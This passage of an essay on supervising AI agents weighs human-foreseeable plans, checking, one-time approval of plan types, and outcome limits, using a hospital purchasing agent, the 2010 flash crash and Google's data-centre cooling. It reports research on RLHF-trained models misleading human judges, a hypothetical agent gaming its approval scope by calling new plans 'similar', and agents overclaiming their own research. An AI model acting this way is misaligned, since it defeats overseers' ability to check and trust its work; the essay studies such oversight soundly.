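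The hospital could run a similar trial by limiting its agent to the number of orders the human buyers place each day. Any savings lost under this cap would have come from placing orders faster or placing more of them. The remaining savings would be harder to interpret, because the agent could still read every price list in the country before each order. A fair trial would also have to slow down the agent's reading and calculating.

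Speed is worth less when an agent has to wait for other people. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan debate how much the outside world will slow AI down. Narayanan argues that agents will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations. Cotra asks whether skills learned in games, code and simulations might carry over, and Narayanan agrees that this would be evidence against his view. Either way, waiting limits the gains from speed. Suppose a project's time is split equally between thinking and waiting for deliveries and permits. An agent that thinks a hundred times faster would need 0.5/100 + 0.5 = 0.505 of the original time, making the project only about twice as fast. Running more copies helps more here, since a thousand copies can wait for a thousand deliveries at once.

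### Broad automation and research

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will create most of its value by taking over ordinary work across the economy, and much less by doing research and development (R&D). The leaders of several AI companies had attributed the larger share of that value to research.

Output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. About half of that came from giving each worker more equipment, which economists call capital deepening. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the growth left over after accounting for added labour and capital. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 points of this to private R&D. Erdil and Barnett add roughly another 0.2 points for public R&D, which has a smaller budget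 but probably wider benefits. Together, these estimates put R&D's contribution at 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or about a fifth.

The US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for R&D. A 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, probably around five times the effect of a 1% increase in R&D. So an owner of many capable agents would usually earn more by using them for ordinary work than for R&D.

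Economists could object that these figures understate the value of research, because a company's discoveries benefit many others who didn't pay for them. Erdil and Barnett reply that 1% more R&D spending would raise output by only about 0.3%, half the figure for labour, even in a model that credits R&D with all growth in total factor productivity. Another objection is that AI systems could improve AI, and the improved systems could do so again, faster each time. They answer that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, so a shortage of computing power would probably stop the process early. They admit that nobody has a good estimate of how far ideas can substitute for experiments, so their answer to this objection is incomplete.

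They also doubt that AI will take over research before other work. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only 6 of the 14 tasks an occupational survey lists for medical scientists, including just one of the five most important. They expect that by the time AI can do the whole job, it will be able to do most other jobs too. Mathematics has turned out differently, with AI solving dozens of famous problems in 2026 while people still did most ordinary jobs. This is less surprising because mathematics depends more on abstract reasoning than any other research field does.

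Output is also an incomplete measure of value. A cure for a common cancer might be worth far more to people than it adds to national income, and a discovery in weapons or computer security might matter mainly because it gives one country power over another, which growth statistics hardly capture.

Even if Erdil and Barnett are right about the economy, their figure of one fifth does not estimate the unforeseeable share, 1 − s. Much R&D follows a plan that any specialist could write, while much ordinary work improves through small, unplanned ideas, which the figures include under headings such as better management and learning by doing. Capital deepening also includes buying machines that someone first had to invent. The figures also describe an economy in which new ideas came from expensive people, and the proportions could change if ideas became cheaper to produce. Still, the figures show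 that spreading known methods has been very valuable, which makes it hard to believe that s is near zero outside tasks chosen for their difficulty.

### Familiar plans carried out in 2026

Computer scientists have long known how to prove that a program meets a stated requirement, with a second program checking every step of the proof, but they seldom do it because it is expensive. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware), took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof code, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make such proofs more common, because people could verify much more software if verification became vastly cheaper.

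Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of reusable code. The project, a collaboration with the company Theorem, began with existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of odd inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash. The engineers turned each test into a theorem stating that the program exits normally on *every* input below a certain size, and Claude wrote the proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the size limit was 64 megabytes and that the work took a few weeks. If each library had needed even a tenth of the effort that went into seL4, or 2 person-years, the whole project would have taken 246 person-years.

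A competent verification team would have followed this plan, so the case passes the test. The comparison with seL4 is generous, though, because the seL4 proof covers what the kernel does, while the library proofs show only that certain parts don't crash in a simplified model of a computer. Claude also patched bugs it found. Those patches change software that other people run, so someone could foresee the plan for the proofs without foreseeing everything the project did.

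A closer match for seL4 is xv6, a kernel of 6,657 lines. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified it with AI agents in 102 days, including the time spent developing the proof framework. (Zeldovich also worked on Anthropic's project.) The agents helped write about 1.6 million lines of proof, and the work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. The two researchers had to write the overall plan themselves in substantial detail, so we know it is a plan people would have followed. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

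Two people working for 102 days is a little over half a person-year, compared with 20 person-years for seL4. This comparison is rough because the two proofs cover different things. For example, the xv6 proof does not rule out one program leaking data to another, or guarantee that every program keeps making progress.

Fermat's Last Theorem is a similar case in pure mathematics. Andrew Wiles published his proof in 1995, and mathematicians had been working for years on a version that a computer could check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own, produced one in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* points out that this is not new mathematics. The plan passes the test in outline. Some of the intermediate theorems may well have been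 ones that no mathematician had thought of, but that did not matter because a program checked them all.

Records for breaking encryption keys also fell. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given very large number. The public record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. Weis (2026) found the factors of an 896-bit number with Claude on September 19 and gives them in *RSA-896*. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, counts this as the second record in 16 days. For both records, agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips, and Weis used machines that were otherwise idle. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* calls the year's records "faster engineering, not a math break".

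Because the method is familiar, people can calculate what more speed would achieve. The work needed to factor a number N with this method, the general number field sieve, grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, an 896-bit number takes nearly seven times as much work to factor as an 829-bit one. A 2,048-bit number, the size in common use, takes about 35 billion times as much as an 896-bit one. *Is RSA broken?* gives the same estimate. So a bank can be fairly sure that faster agents using the sieve won't break its keys soon, but it couldn't be sure of that if the agents found a better method.

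Research on AI itself more often calls for new methods, and agents cannot yet take it over. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Owen and Bye of Epoch AI answer "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Their answer alone doesn't show that agents lack new ideas, because AI research also includes plenty of work with known methods.

If agents can't yet find good new strategies in a field, a tight bound there excludes very little. That may be true of AI research in late 2026, but not of mathematics, where models found constructions that surprised specialists in the same month. One likely reason is that a model can check a step in a proof almost instantly and for almost no money, whereas testing an idea about training is expensive and gives a noisy result.

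None of these cases gives a value for s. The verification and factoring teams chose tasks they already had a plan for, so their projects overrepresent familiar work, just as lists of open problems overrepresent new ideas. The cases do show that cost alone was holding back some difficult and valuable work.

### Familiar acts with an unfamiliar total

A well-known strategy can still have unforeseen results. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traces the start of this "flash crash" to an ordinary transaction made when traders were already nervous. An investment firm wanted to protect its shareholdings against a fall in prices, so it set out to sell 75,000 E-mini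 contracts, which track an index of 500 large companies and were worth about $4.1 billion in total.

The firm left the selling to a program, which aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If V(t) is the number of contracts that all traders exchanged in minute t, the program's target for the next minute was

S(t + 1) = 0.09 × V(t)

This limits a seller to a modest share of the market as long as volume is a fair sign of how many people want to buy, but that afternoon it wasn't. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then rapidly traded them among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The program counted this trading as demand. If volume rises from 20,000 contracts a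 minute to 100,000 because traders are reselling the same contracts, the target rises from 1,800 a minute to 9,000, even though no new buyers want to keep them.

The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes as the price fell. Then an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover. By then the disruption had spread to individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades in shares at prices over 60% away from their values moments earlier. In 2015 US authorities charged a London trader with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and said these orders had also contributed to the crash.

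The program's plan passes the test because any competent trading desk could have written it. A supervisor who checked the sales one at a time would have had no reason to stop any of them. The hospital's two hundred antibiotic orders are a similar case. Such cases are a serious problem for the speed-and-scale reply because a plan can pass the test and still fall outside a tight bound.

The best answer is to limit totals and rates as well as individual actions. A ceiling on contracts per hour, or an instruction to stop if the price fell by 1%, would have restrained the program even if nobody had foreseen how other traders would behave. Either limit would have slowed the sale somewhat. Earlier that year, the same firm had taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts using methods that took account of price and time. The program finished in about 20 minutes, but the time saved was of little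 use to the firm because it was selling into a collapse it had helped to cause.

Limits of this kind keep the agent at scales people have some experience with, so the hospital loses part of the benefit of scale at first. It could recover that benefit by raising the limits gradually. A weekly spending cap of $50,000 that doubled every month would reach $3.2 million after six months, and the staff could stop raising it when suppliers began to run short. Gradual increases are safer than one large jump, but some danger remains because a market can absorb one size of order without trouble and break down at the next.

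### Fast research and unforeseen findings

Research is a harder case, because people do it to find out what they don't know. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 compounds a year, and one compound in 10,000 does something nobody would have predicted, so the laboratory gets a surprise about once a decade. An agent that tests 10 million a year by the same procedure gets a thousand surprises a year. A competent team with enough staff would have followed the same plan, but the laboratory now has more unforeseen findings than it can easily examine. Christiano's prediction that AI systems will do science in a recognizable way is therefore less reassuring about what they will discover.

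A defender of the reply can accept this and still argue for a tight bound by separating finding something from acting on it. The hospital can let its agent search the patient records at full speed, because the search produces a list of proposals. The envelope can then require a pharmacist's approval before the agent buys the antibiotic. This works when the research itself has little effect on the world, as with proofs or the analysis of existing records. It works less well when the experiments are risky, for instance if they involve live viruses or software that can reach the internet.

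It also moves the difficulty to the pharmacists. If they reject every proposal whose merit they could not have predicted, the hospital loses the value of the search, but if they approve proposals they don't understand, the bound is no longer tight. The speed-and-scale reply doesn't resolve this, because by this stage the value no longer lies in doing known things.

### Rivals with looser bounds

Principals may also have competitors who accept strategies from their agents without foreseeing them. Cotra and Narayanan discuss a future in which people are chief executives only on paper, because a company that did not let its AI make the decisions would lose to companies that did. Narayanan thinks the world is heading that way gradually, over decades, but isn't sure that this is a safety risk. He compares it to dependence on the internet, which no company today could do without. The comparison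 is weaker for unforeseen strategies, since a manager who relies on the internet can still read the company's plan.

Another of Narayanan's points strengthens the objection. A company needs an edge over others to succeed, and an AI that every company can use gives none of them an edge. Familiar strategies also stop giving an edge once everyone can carry them out. If every trading firm has an agent that compares prices each second, comparing prices earns nothing extra, and any remaining advantage has to come from something the others haven't thought of. Competition can therefore lower the foreseeable share of a company's profit even when the foreseeable share of the benefit to society stays high.

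How much a tight bound hurts depends on the contest. Suppose a company with a loose bound grows by 10% a year and a rival with a tight bound grows by s times that. If s is 0.95, the rival is about 9% smaller than the company after 20 years, which it could probably survive. If s is 0.5, it is about 60% smaller. In a war or a race for a patent, where the winner takes nearly everything, even the smaller handicap might make it lose. The hospital, by contrast, loses almost nothing when a hospital in another city saves more on drugs.

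The calculation leaves out the harm that the looser company risks. If that company bears the harm itself, one bad year can wipe out many years of extra growth, and the more cautious company may end up ahead. Carrying out known strategies faster can also be an advantage in itself. Narayanan recalls a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which automated systems attacked and defended computers, and the defences had to respond within seconds instead of days.

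The objection is hardest to answer when the harm falls on other people. A firm that profits from a loose limit while the public is harmed by its mistakes has no reason to tighten that limit, and a careful rival can't force it to. A limit that applies to every competitor removes the disadvantage of being careful. The five-second pause in 2010 stopped all trading in the contract at once, so obeying it put no firm at a disadvantage.

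## Recognizing a good solution one could not have found

Even if most of the hospital's savings come from familiar work, the group would also like to keep the shared infusion vials and the expensive antibiotic. It could let the agent propose anything but carry out only what a pharmacist has understood and approved. The pharmacist would foresee the consequences after hearing the plan but before anyone acted on it. Premise 3 is false for every plan she can understand this way, because its consequences are foreseen even though nobody anticipated the solution. The usefulness of this reply depends on how often people can judge plans they couldn't have produced, and on how long it takes them.

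### Checking and producing

In point 19 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano answers Yudkowsky's claim that people could not check an AI's plan for preventing a catastrophe. He calls the claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in practical research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

When a reader asked for examples, Christiano gave some from fields he had worked in or knew something about. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognize an important new idea without being able to come up with it. People can tell whether someone has written good software if they can use it, ask how it works and see thorough tests. Confirming that quantum mechanics explains known phenomena is much easier than inventing it, and testing a graphics chip is much easier than building one. He thought the same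 was true of philosophy and forecasting, though with less objective evidence.

In most of these examples, the person checking has help. The programmer explains the code, the physicist can compare the theory with decades of experiments, and anyone can run the chip. The examples show that checking is easy when the producer explains the work and a trial is quick. The hospital's agent can explain its plans, but a trial of a new purchasing plan may take months.

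Computer science has an exact version of the claim for some problems. One of them, 3-SAT, asks whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions. Each condition specifies values for three variables and holds if at least one of them has its specified value. Checking a proposed answer takes one pass through the list. Finding an answer by trying every combination can take 2^n attempts, which is about 10^30 for 100 variables. Most computer scientists believe that finding answers must be much slower than checking them, but nobody has proved it.

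### Defects that buyers miss

Checking a 3-SAT answer is easy because every condition is written down. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people who delegate work usually can't write down every condition it must meet. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he considers things in his house, such as the keyboard, carpet and refrigerator. He expects that if he researched one of them in depth, he would usually find it bad in ways he had never noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Manufacturers gain little by fixing defects that buyers don't notice. He expects work delegated to AI to have the same problem, because people don't fully know what they want or what to pay attention to.

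Wentworth says he could not write a formal test that only the best refrigerator for him, judged by his own long-term values, would pass. If an AI gave him a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator was the best, he couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were correct. He has a similar problem with code from a contractor, because stating exactly what he wants in a formal language can take as much work as writing the program.

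A commenter replies that when he learns more about popular products, he mostly discovers clever features. He adds that a purchase only has to make the buyer's life better, even if a better one was possible. That is a good answer for much of what the hospital does, since it still benefits from a saving that could have been larger. Wentworth's argument is stronger when the hidden defect leaves people worse off, as with the blood thinner that sends patients back with internal bleeding.

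Wentworth and Christiano have also argued about portable air conditioners. Wentworth thinks that single-hose models are bad in a way that buyers overlook. After both men made predictions, he tested how much a second hose helps. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* reports that, by the measure Wentworth had registered in advance, the second hose helped much less than either expected. He then concluded that the measure had mostly failed to capture what he intended. He preferred another analysis of the same data, but told readers to treat it with suspicion because he had not planned it beforehand. Checking can be hard even when a trial is easy to run, since two careful people had this much trouble judging a household appliance while it was running.

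### Move 37

Go gives a cleaner test, because the rules determine who wins. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol and astonished professionals with move 37 of the second game. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it down towards the edge. Players usually make this move on the fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth, which according to conventional teaching lets the opponent secure too much territory along the side. AlphaGo's model of human play estimated a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that a person would choose the move. AlphaGo won the game, and stronger programs have since rated the move as correct.

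In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, podcast host Filan argues from the video of the match that people grasped AlphaGo's move against Lee soon after they saw it. Lee was away from the table when AlphaGo played it. When he came back, he thought about it for a long time rather than treating it as a blunder. The commentators called it unusual and then seemed to follow the idea. Filan adds that they still didn't see why it was the *best* move and remained somewhat sceptical.

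So the professionals saw that the move was reasonable, but not that it was brilliant. A supervisor who stops only the moves she thinks are blunders would have let AlphaGo play it, but one who insists on understanding why a move is better than the usual one might have refused.

Filan thinks some opening moves that AI programs introduced are harder cases, because they looked wrong even after people had seen them. A player would think of an obvious reply that seemed to punish the move, and the program would answer with something the player hadn't considered. After this happened two or three more times, the player would see that the obvious reply wasn't so good. This often took about ten further moves, in a game that typically lasts about 200.

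People came to understand these openings by raising objections and seeing how the program responded. This is easy on a Go board, because players can take the stones back. The hospital's pharmacists could do some of it on paper. For example, they could ask what happens if a supplier raises its price, and the agent could name a second supplier. But they can't settle every objection that way. To find out whether a ward runs short in February, they would have to wait until then. The method also requires people to be able to judge the position at the end of the sequence, as a strong Go player usually can.

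Filan notes that later Go programs do not rate all of AlphaGo's strange moves as good, so a supervisor who always deferred to AlphaGo would have approved some mistakes.

Filan's guest, David Lindner of Google DeepMind, says he often reads a student's research proposal and thinks it is a great idea that he would not have had himself. Lindner works on MONA, a training method that relies on judgments like this. His example is encouraging, but a supervisor usually knows more about the field than the student does, while a person judging a superhuman agent would know less than the agent.

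### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether people can learn from a much stronger player. The researchers used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess without studying human games. They searched its neural network's activity for patterns that corresponded to chess concepts. They kept the concepts that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games and that a weaker version of the network could learn from examples. For each remaining concept, they made puzzles from positions in which it determined AlphaZero's move.

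Four top grandmasters each solved puzzles without help, then studied puzzles together with the lines of play AlphaZero chose, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts in words. All four scored higher on the final puzzles than on the first ones, by about 6 to 42 percentage points.

The gains are hard to interpret. Each stage had only a dozen or so puzzles, so the smallest gain amounts to about one more correct answer. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so practice may explain part of the improvement. More importantly, the researchers discarded the great majority of the concepts they found because the weaker network could not learn them. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn some of what a superhuman player knows, but not how much. Its subjects were also among the best chess players in the world, and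 few organisations have anyone comparable to judge their agent's plans.

### A refutation simplified within days

The *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, stated that 3-SAT is hard in a precise sense. For some constant c > 0, every algorithm that solves it would need at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of the new algorithm for n variables and m conditions as

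(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

The second exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c, however small, so the hypothesis is false.

By the time Fortnow wrote, two days after the release, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted simpler proofs, aiming for simplicity instead of the fastest possible algorithm. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof. In their account, quoted in Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026), they credit the main ideas to themselves. They also say they used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem, explore possible constructions and formalize their sketches, so AI helped people understand a result that AI had produced.

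Specialists had not anticipated the solution, but within two days they could also describe the main consequences of the refutation, which is strong evidence against premise 3 in its general form. Fortnow explains that many other problems looked hard only on the assumption that the hypothesis was true. Those results have lost their support, but the problems may still be hard. The algorithm gives nothing new for the Traveling Salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

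Fortnow had not verified the proof when he wrote this, but OpenAI had released a version for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and he thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. He could work out the consequences from the statement of the theorem without following the whole proof. A pharmacist can sometimes work out the consequences of a plan without following all the reasoning behind it, for example when the plan only moves appointments within a week.

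Understanding doesn't always come so quickly. When Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), it noted in a label that people understood "some parts" of it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a more extreme case, because mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but will probably need years to understand why. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof's 17 million lines within about a day. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take someone almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, offers a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems, but that draft assumes thirteen hypotheses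 that it does not prove.

### Missing facts and persuasive mistakes

A clear explanation doesn't help if the person judging a plan lacks facts that the plan depends on. Wentworth imagines reading a paper claiming that a certain protein controls inflammation after skull surgery. He could look for bad statistics or clumsily invented data, but he couldn't tell from the paper alone whether the result was right. The pharmacists considering the expensive antibiotic are in the same position, as was the medieval household looking at drawings of an air conditioner. The pharmacists could get the missing facts by using the drug on one ward for three months and comparing that ward with the others, but the delay would lose them any saving that depended on buying before a price rise.

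People can also be too easily convinced. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied the common method of training a model on human ratings of its answers. They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. After the training, people approved more of the model's answers, but the answers were no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a reading task and by 18.3% on a programming task. The training rewarded the model for approval, and it became more persuasive without anyone telling it to deceive.

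Those models are now old, but Owen and Bye warn about the claims current agents make for their own research, which suggests that the problem persists.

Christiano is more hopeful about careful judges. He argues that a company trying to make hardware that people will *think* is useful will usually end up making useful hardware, because useless hardware that passes every test would be harder to make, and someone else could point out the trick. Wen and colleagues' results don't contradict this, since their judges had only a few minutes, but they show what happens when approval is easy to win. A pharmacist with two hundred proposals waiting is more like those judges than like an engineer testing a chip, because the pharmacist has little time for each proposal.

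Critics do help find errors in proofs. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the mistake. On the day of the Riemann announcement, a mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

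Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes a similar routine for everyday research. When a model gives him a promising argument, he asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with it, then reads the argument critically himself. He doesn't treat the models' agreement as conclusive, because their errors are not independent. Three models that each miss a certain kind of flaw 30% of the time would all miss it only 2.7% of the time if their errors were independent, but still 30% of the time if they always missed it in the same cases.

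It is also easier to confirm that a plan has a particular flaw than to confirm that it has none. Wentworth argues that people would rarely notice flaws that nobody can recognize, even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano's answer is to send back any plan that isn't clearly good and ask for a version that is. That would protect the hospital from many bad plans, but it would also reject good plans whose merit is hard to see, which the reply was supposed to save.

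### When checking pays

The reply about recognition also conflicts with the reply about speed. If someone has to read every plan, the agent can act only as fast as people read, but the hospital gave it authority so that it would not have to wait for them. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 plans a day and a pharmacist needs ten minutes to read each. Reading them all would take about 167 hours, or about 21 pharmacists working eight-hour days.

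Mathematicians already have this problem. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimates a productivity gain of only about 50% from AI, although AI often does in minutes what used to take hours. The gain is limited partly because AI is still bad at some of the remaining work, and partly because people need time to understand the results, however good AI becomes. dynomight still thinks that people could go a lot faster without giving up human understanding. When Aaronson (2026) heard about the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, he compared the new results to a buffet that keeps arriving while people struggle to digest the earlier courses.

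If people can't check everything, they need to know which checks are worth the time. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and accept the result, or give it to an AI and check the result. Let p be the chance that the AI's output is right, and φ the chance that a check catches an error. Let V be the difference in value between success and failure. A worker who catches an error redoes the task at cost C and succeeds with probability q. A check that costs c is worth making when

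(1 − p) × φ × (qV − C) > c

Checking is therefore worthwhile when the AI is often wrong, the stakes are high and the worker is good at spotting errors. If the worker can't recognize errors at all, φ is zero and checking isn't worthwhile, however high the stakes.

The model needs two changes to fit the hospital's case. It assumes that the worker can redo the task by hand, but a pharmacist who rejects a plan she couldn't have found has to go back to the old way of buying. It also assumes that a check never rejects a correct output, whereas people can easily reject good plans that look strange. Let L be the loss from a bad plan, G the gain from a good one, and ψ the chance that the pharmacist rejects a good plan. Measured against the old way of buying, a check then pays when

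(1 − p)φL − pψG > c

Suppose 95% of the agent's plans are good, a good one saves $3,000, a bad one costs $7,000, and the pharmacist catches half of the bad ones at a cost of $100 per check. If she never rejects a good plan, each check prevents an expected loss of $175 and is worth making. If she rejects one good plan in twenty, the hospital also loses an expected $142.50 per plan, and checking costs more than it saves.

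Checking plans becomes less worthwhile as the agent improves. If 99% of its plans are good, a check prevents an expected loss of only $35, so it isn't worth the $100 it costs, even if the pharmacist makes no mistakes with good plans. But if a bad plan could cost $1 million, the same check prevents an expected loss of $5,000. The hospital should therefore save its pharmacists' time for the plans that could do the most damage. However, it has to identify those plans before anyone has read them, and each of the two hundred antibiotic orders would have looked harmless.

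The person checking the AI's work may also care less about the result than the organisation does. Huang and colleagues show that a worker can then rationally skip checks that the organisation would want. In their model the best choice is nearly always to delegate everything or nothing, so two workers of almost equal skill can behave completely differently. A better AI can make results worse for the organisation, because people who are poor at checking may stop doing the work themselves. Huang and colleagues find that organisations can counter this by rewarding checks they can observe, though such rewards don't make anyone better at recognizing errors.

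Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with data on doctors reading chest X-rays. One clinician correctly assessed all 14 possible conditions in 17 of 38 cases (44.7%) when working alone and in 15 (39.5%) with the AI's help, which cut the time taken by about a third. The AI alone did so in 14 cases (36.8%). They infer that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors, despite spending most of the remaining time on checking. That estimate rests on the one-case difference between the AI alone and the clinician with the AI. The example shows how an organisation could estimate the value of checking from its own records, but it is too small to show how well doctors check AI in general.

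### Approving a kind of plan once

The hospital could recover much of the lost speed by approving a kind of plan once and letting the agent use it many times. If a pharmacist spends five hours studying the proposal to book infusion patients on the same morning, and the agent then does this on 250 mornings a year, her reading time averages 72 seconds a morning. Total reading time would then depend on how many new kinds of plan the agent invents rather than how often it acts.

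People may also judge a whole plan more carefully than a stream of single requests, as the figures from Anthropic's coding agent suggested.

How well this works depends on what counts as the same kind of plan. "Book patients who need this drug on one morning, within the same week, if their doctors agree" covers actions whose effects the pharmacist can foresee. "Reschedule patients whenever it saves money" would permit the same bookings, but also delaying someone's cancer treatment. A broader approval saves more time, but she understands less of what it permits. She can't avoid this by letting the agent decide whether a new plan is similar enough to an old one, because an agent trained to save money has an incentive to judge them similar.

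Even a narrow approval can go wrong when the agent uses it often. If every hospital in the region books its infusions on Monday mornings, the supplier may run out, even if each hospital studied its own plan carefully. Conditions also change. An approval that was sound when a drug had four suppliers may be dangerous when it has one. The group can limit how many times the agent uses a plan and make each approval expire after a few months.

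It can also review a sample of the results, but rare failures are easy to miss. If one run in a hundred goes wrong, a pharmacist who looks at 20 random runs has an 18% chance of seeing a failure. She would need to look at about 300 to have a 95% chance, and she would still have to recognize the failure.

Approving a kind of plan doesn't help with a plan that the agent will use only once. People still have time to study some of these plans. If an entirely new way of buying drugs would save the hospital $2 million a year, studying it for three months costs $500,000 in delayed savings, which may be worth it to avoid a serious shortage. But a security team whose agent has found an unfamiliar way to stop a data leak can't wait even ten minutes, so it has to decide in advance how much damage the agent may do without review.

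## Fixing the limits on results and leaving the method open

A security team can limit results by deciding beforehand how much damage its agent may do. It could let the agent stop the data leak in any way it finds, as long as no critical service goes down for more than five minutes and the agent deletes no records. The team then knows the worst a plan may do without knowing the plan. This is another way to reject premise 3, because the solution is unanticipated but its consequences stay within a range people chose.

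The hospital could do the same by replacing its list of permitted purchases with limits on what the purchases lead to. In symbols, the agent looks for the method m with the greatest benefit B(m), subject to k limits:

maximise B(m) subject to gᵢ(m) ≤ Lᵢ for i = 1, …, k

Each gᵢ measures one result that people want to keep low, and Lᵢ is the highest value they will accept. For example, g₁ could be the number of days that any ward spends with less than a week's stock, with L₁ set at zero. The formula puts no other condition on m, so the agent can use a method that nobody has thought of. The envelope is a tight bound if the limits cover every consequence that matters, and a loose one otherwise.

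Let r be the fraction of the total benefit G that remains under the limits. A limit on results doesn't reduce the benefit when the agent's best method already stays within it, so r can be well above the foreseeable share s. Suppose again that the pharmacists foresaw the strategies behind 80% of the hospital's possible $10 million in savings, and that limits on results would preserve 95%. The hospital then saves $1.5 million a year more than it would by permitting only familiar strategies. The extra freedom is worthwhile unless it adds more than $1.5 million a year in expected harm. If a shortage would cost $60 million, that means raising the yearly chance of a shortage by more than 2.5 percentage points.

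### Cooling a data centre

Google has used this arrangement to cool its data centres. In 2016 Google and DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings, which operators then entered themselves. The operators found this too much work and asked whether the system could make the changes directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the version that made the changes itself.

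Every five minutes the system read thousands of sensors, and its neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. It chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those that met safety constraints written by the operators. The data centre's control system then checked the chosen settings against its own constraints before applying them. If the AI still broke a constraint, control passed automatically to a neutral state, and operators could return to the ordinary cooling rules at any time.

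The system surprised its operators with methods it found within these limits. One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, said it learned to use winter weather to make the water colder than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Nobody had to think of this beforehand or approve it, because the limits applied whatever method the system used.

Over nine months, the improvement over the data centres' past performance rose from 12% to around 30%. These figures measure energy used per unit of cooling, so the saving on a data centre's whole electricity bill would have been smaller. Gamble and Gao add that the engineers had deliberately kept the system to a narrower operating range for safety and reliability, accepting smaller energy savings. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

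They did not publish an estimate of the savings they gave up, so nobody can calculate r. The system saved 30%, so the limits preserved three-quarters of the benefit if the wider range would have saved 40%, and about nine-tenths if it would have saved 33%. Either way, 30% is a good result for a system under tight limits, since Google's engineers had already worked hard to improve the equipment.

One safeguard did restrict the methods, though without specifying any. The system estimated its confidence in each possible action and discarded those with low confidence. A system that learns from data is usually least confident about settings unlike any it has seen, so this filter probably removed many of the most original ideas along with the most dangerous ones. It would have removed fewer as the training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million during the nine months.

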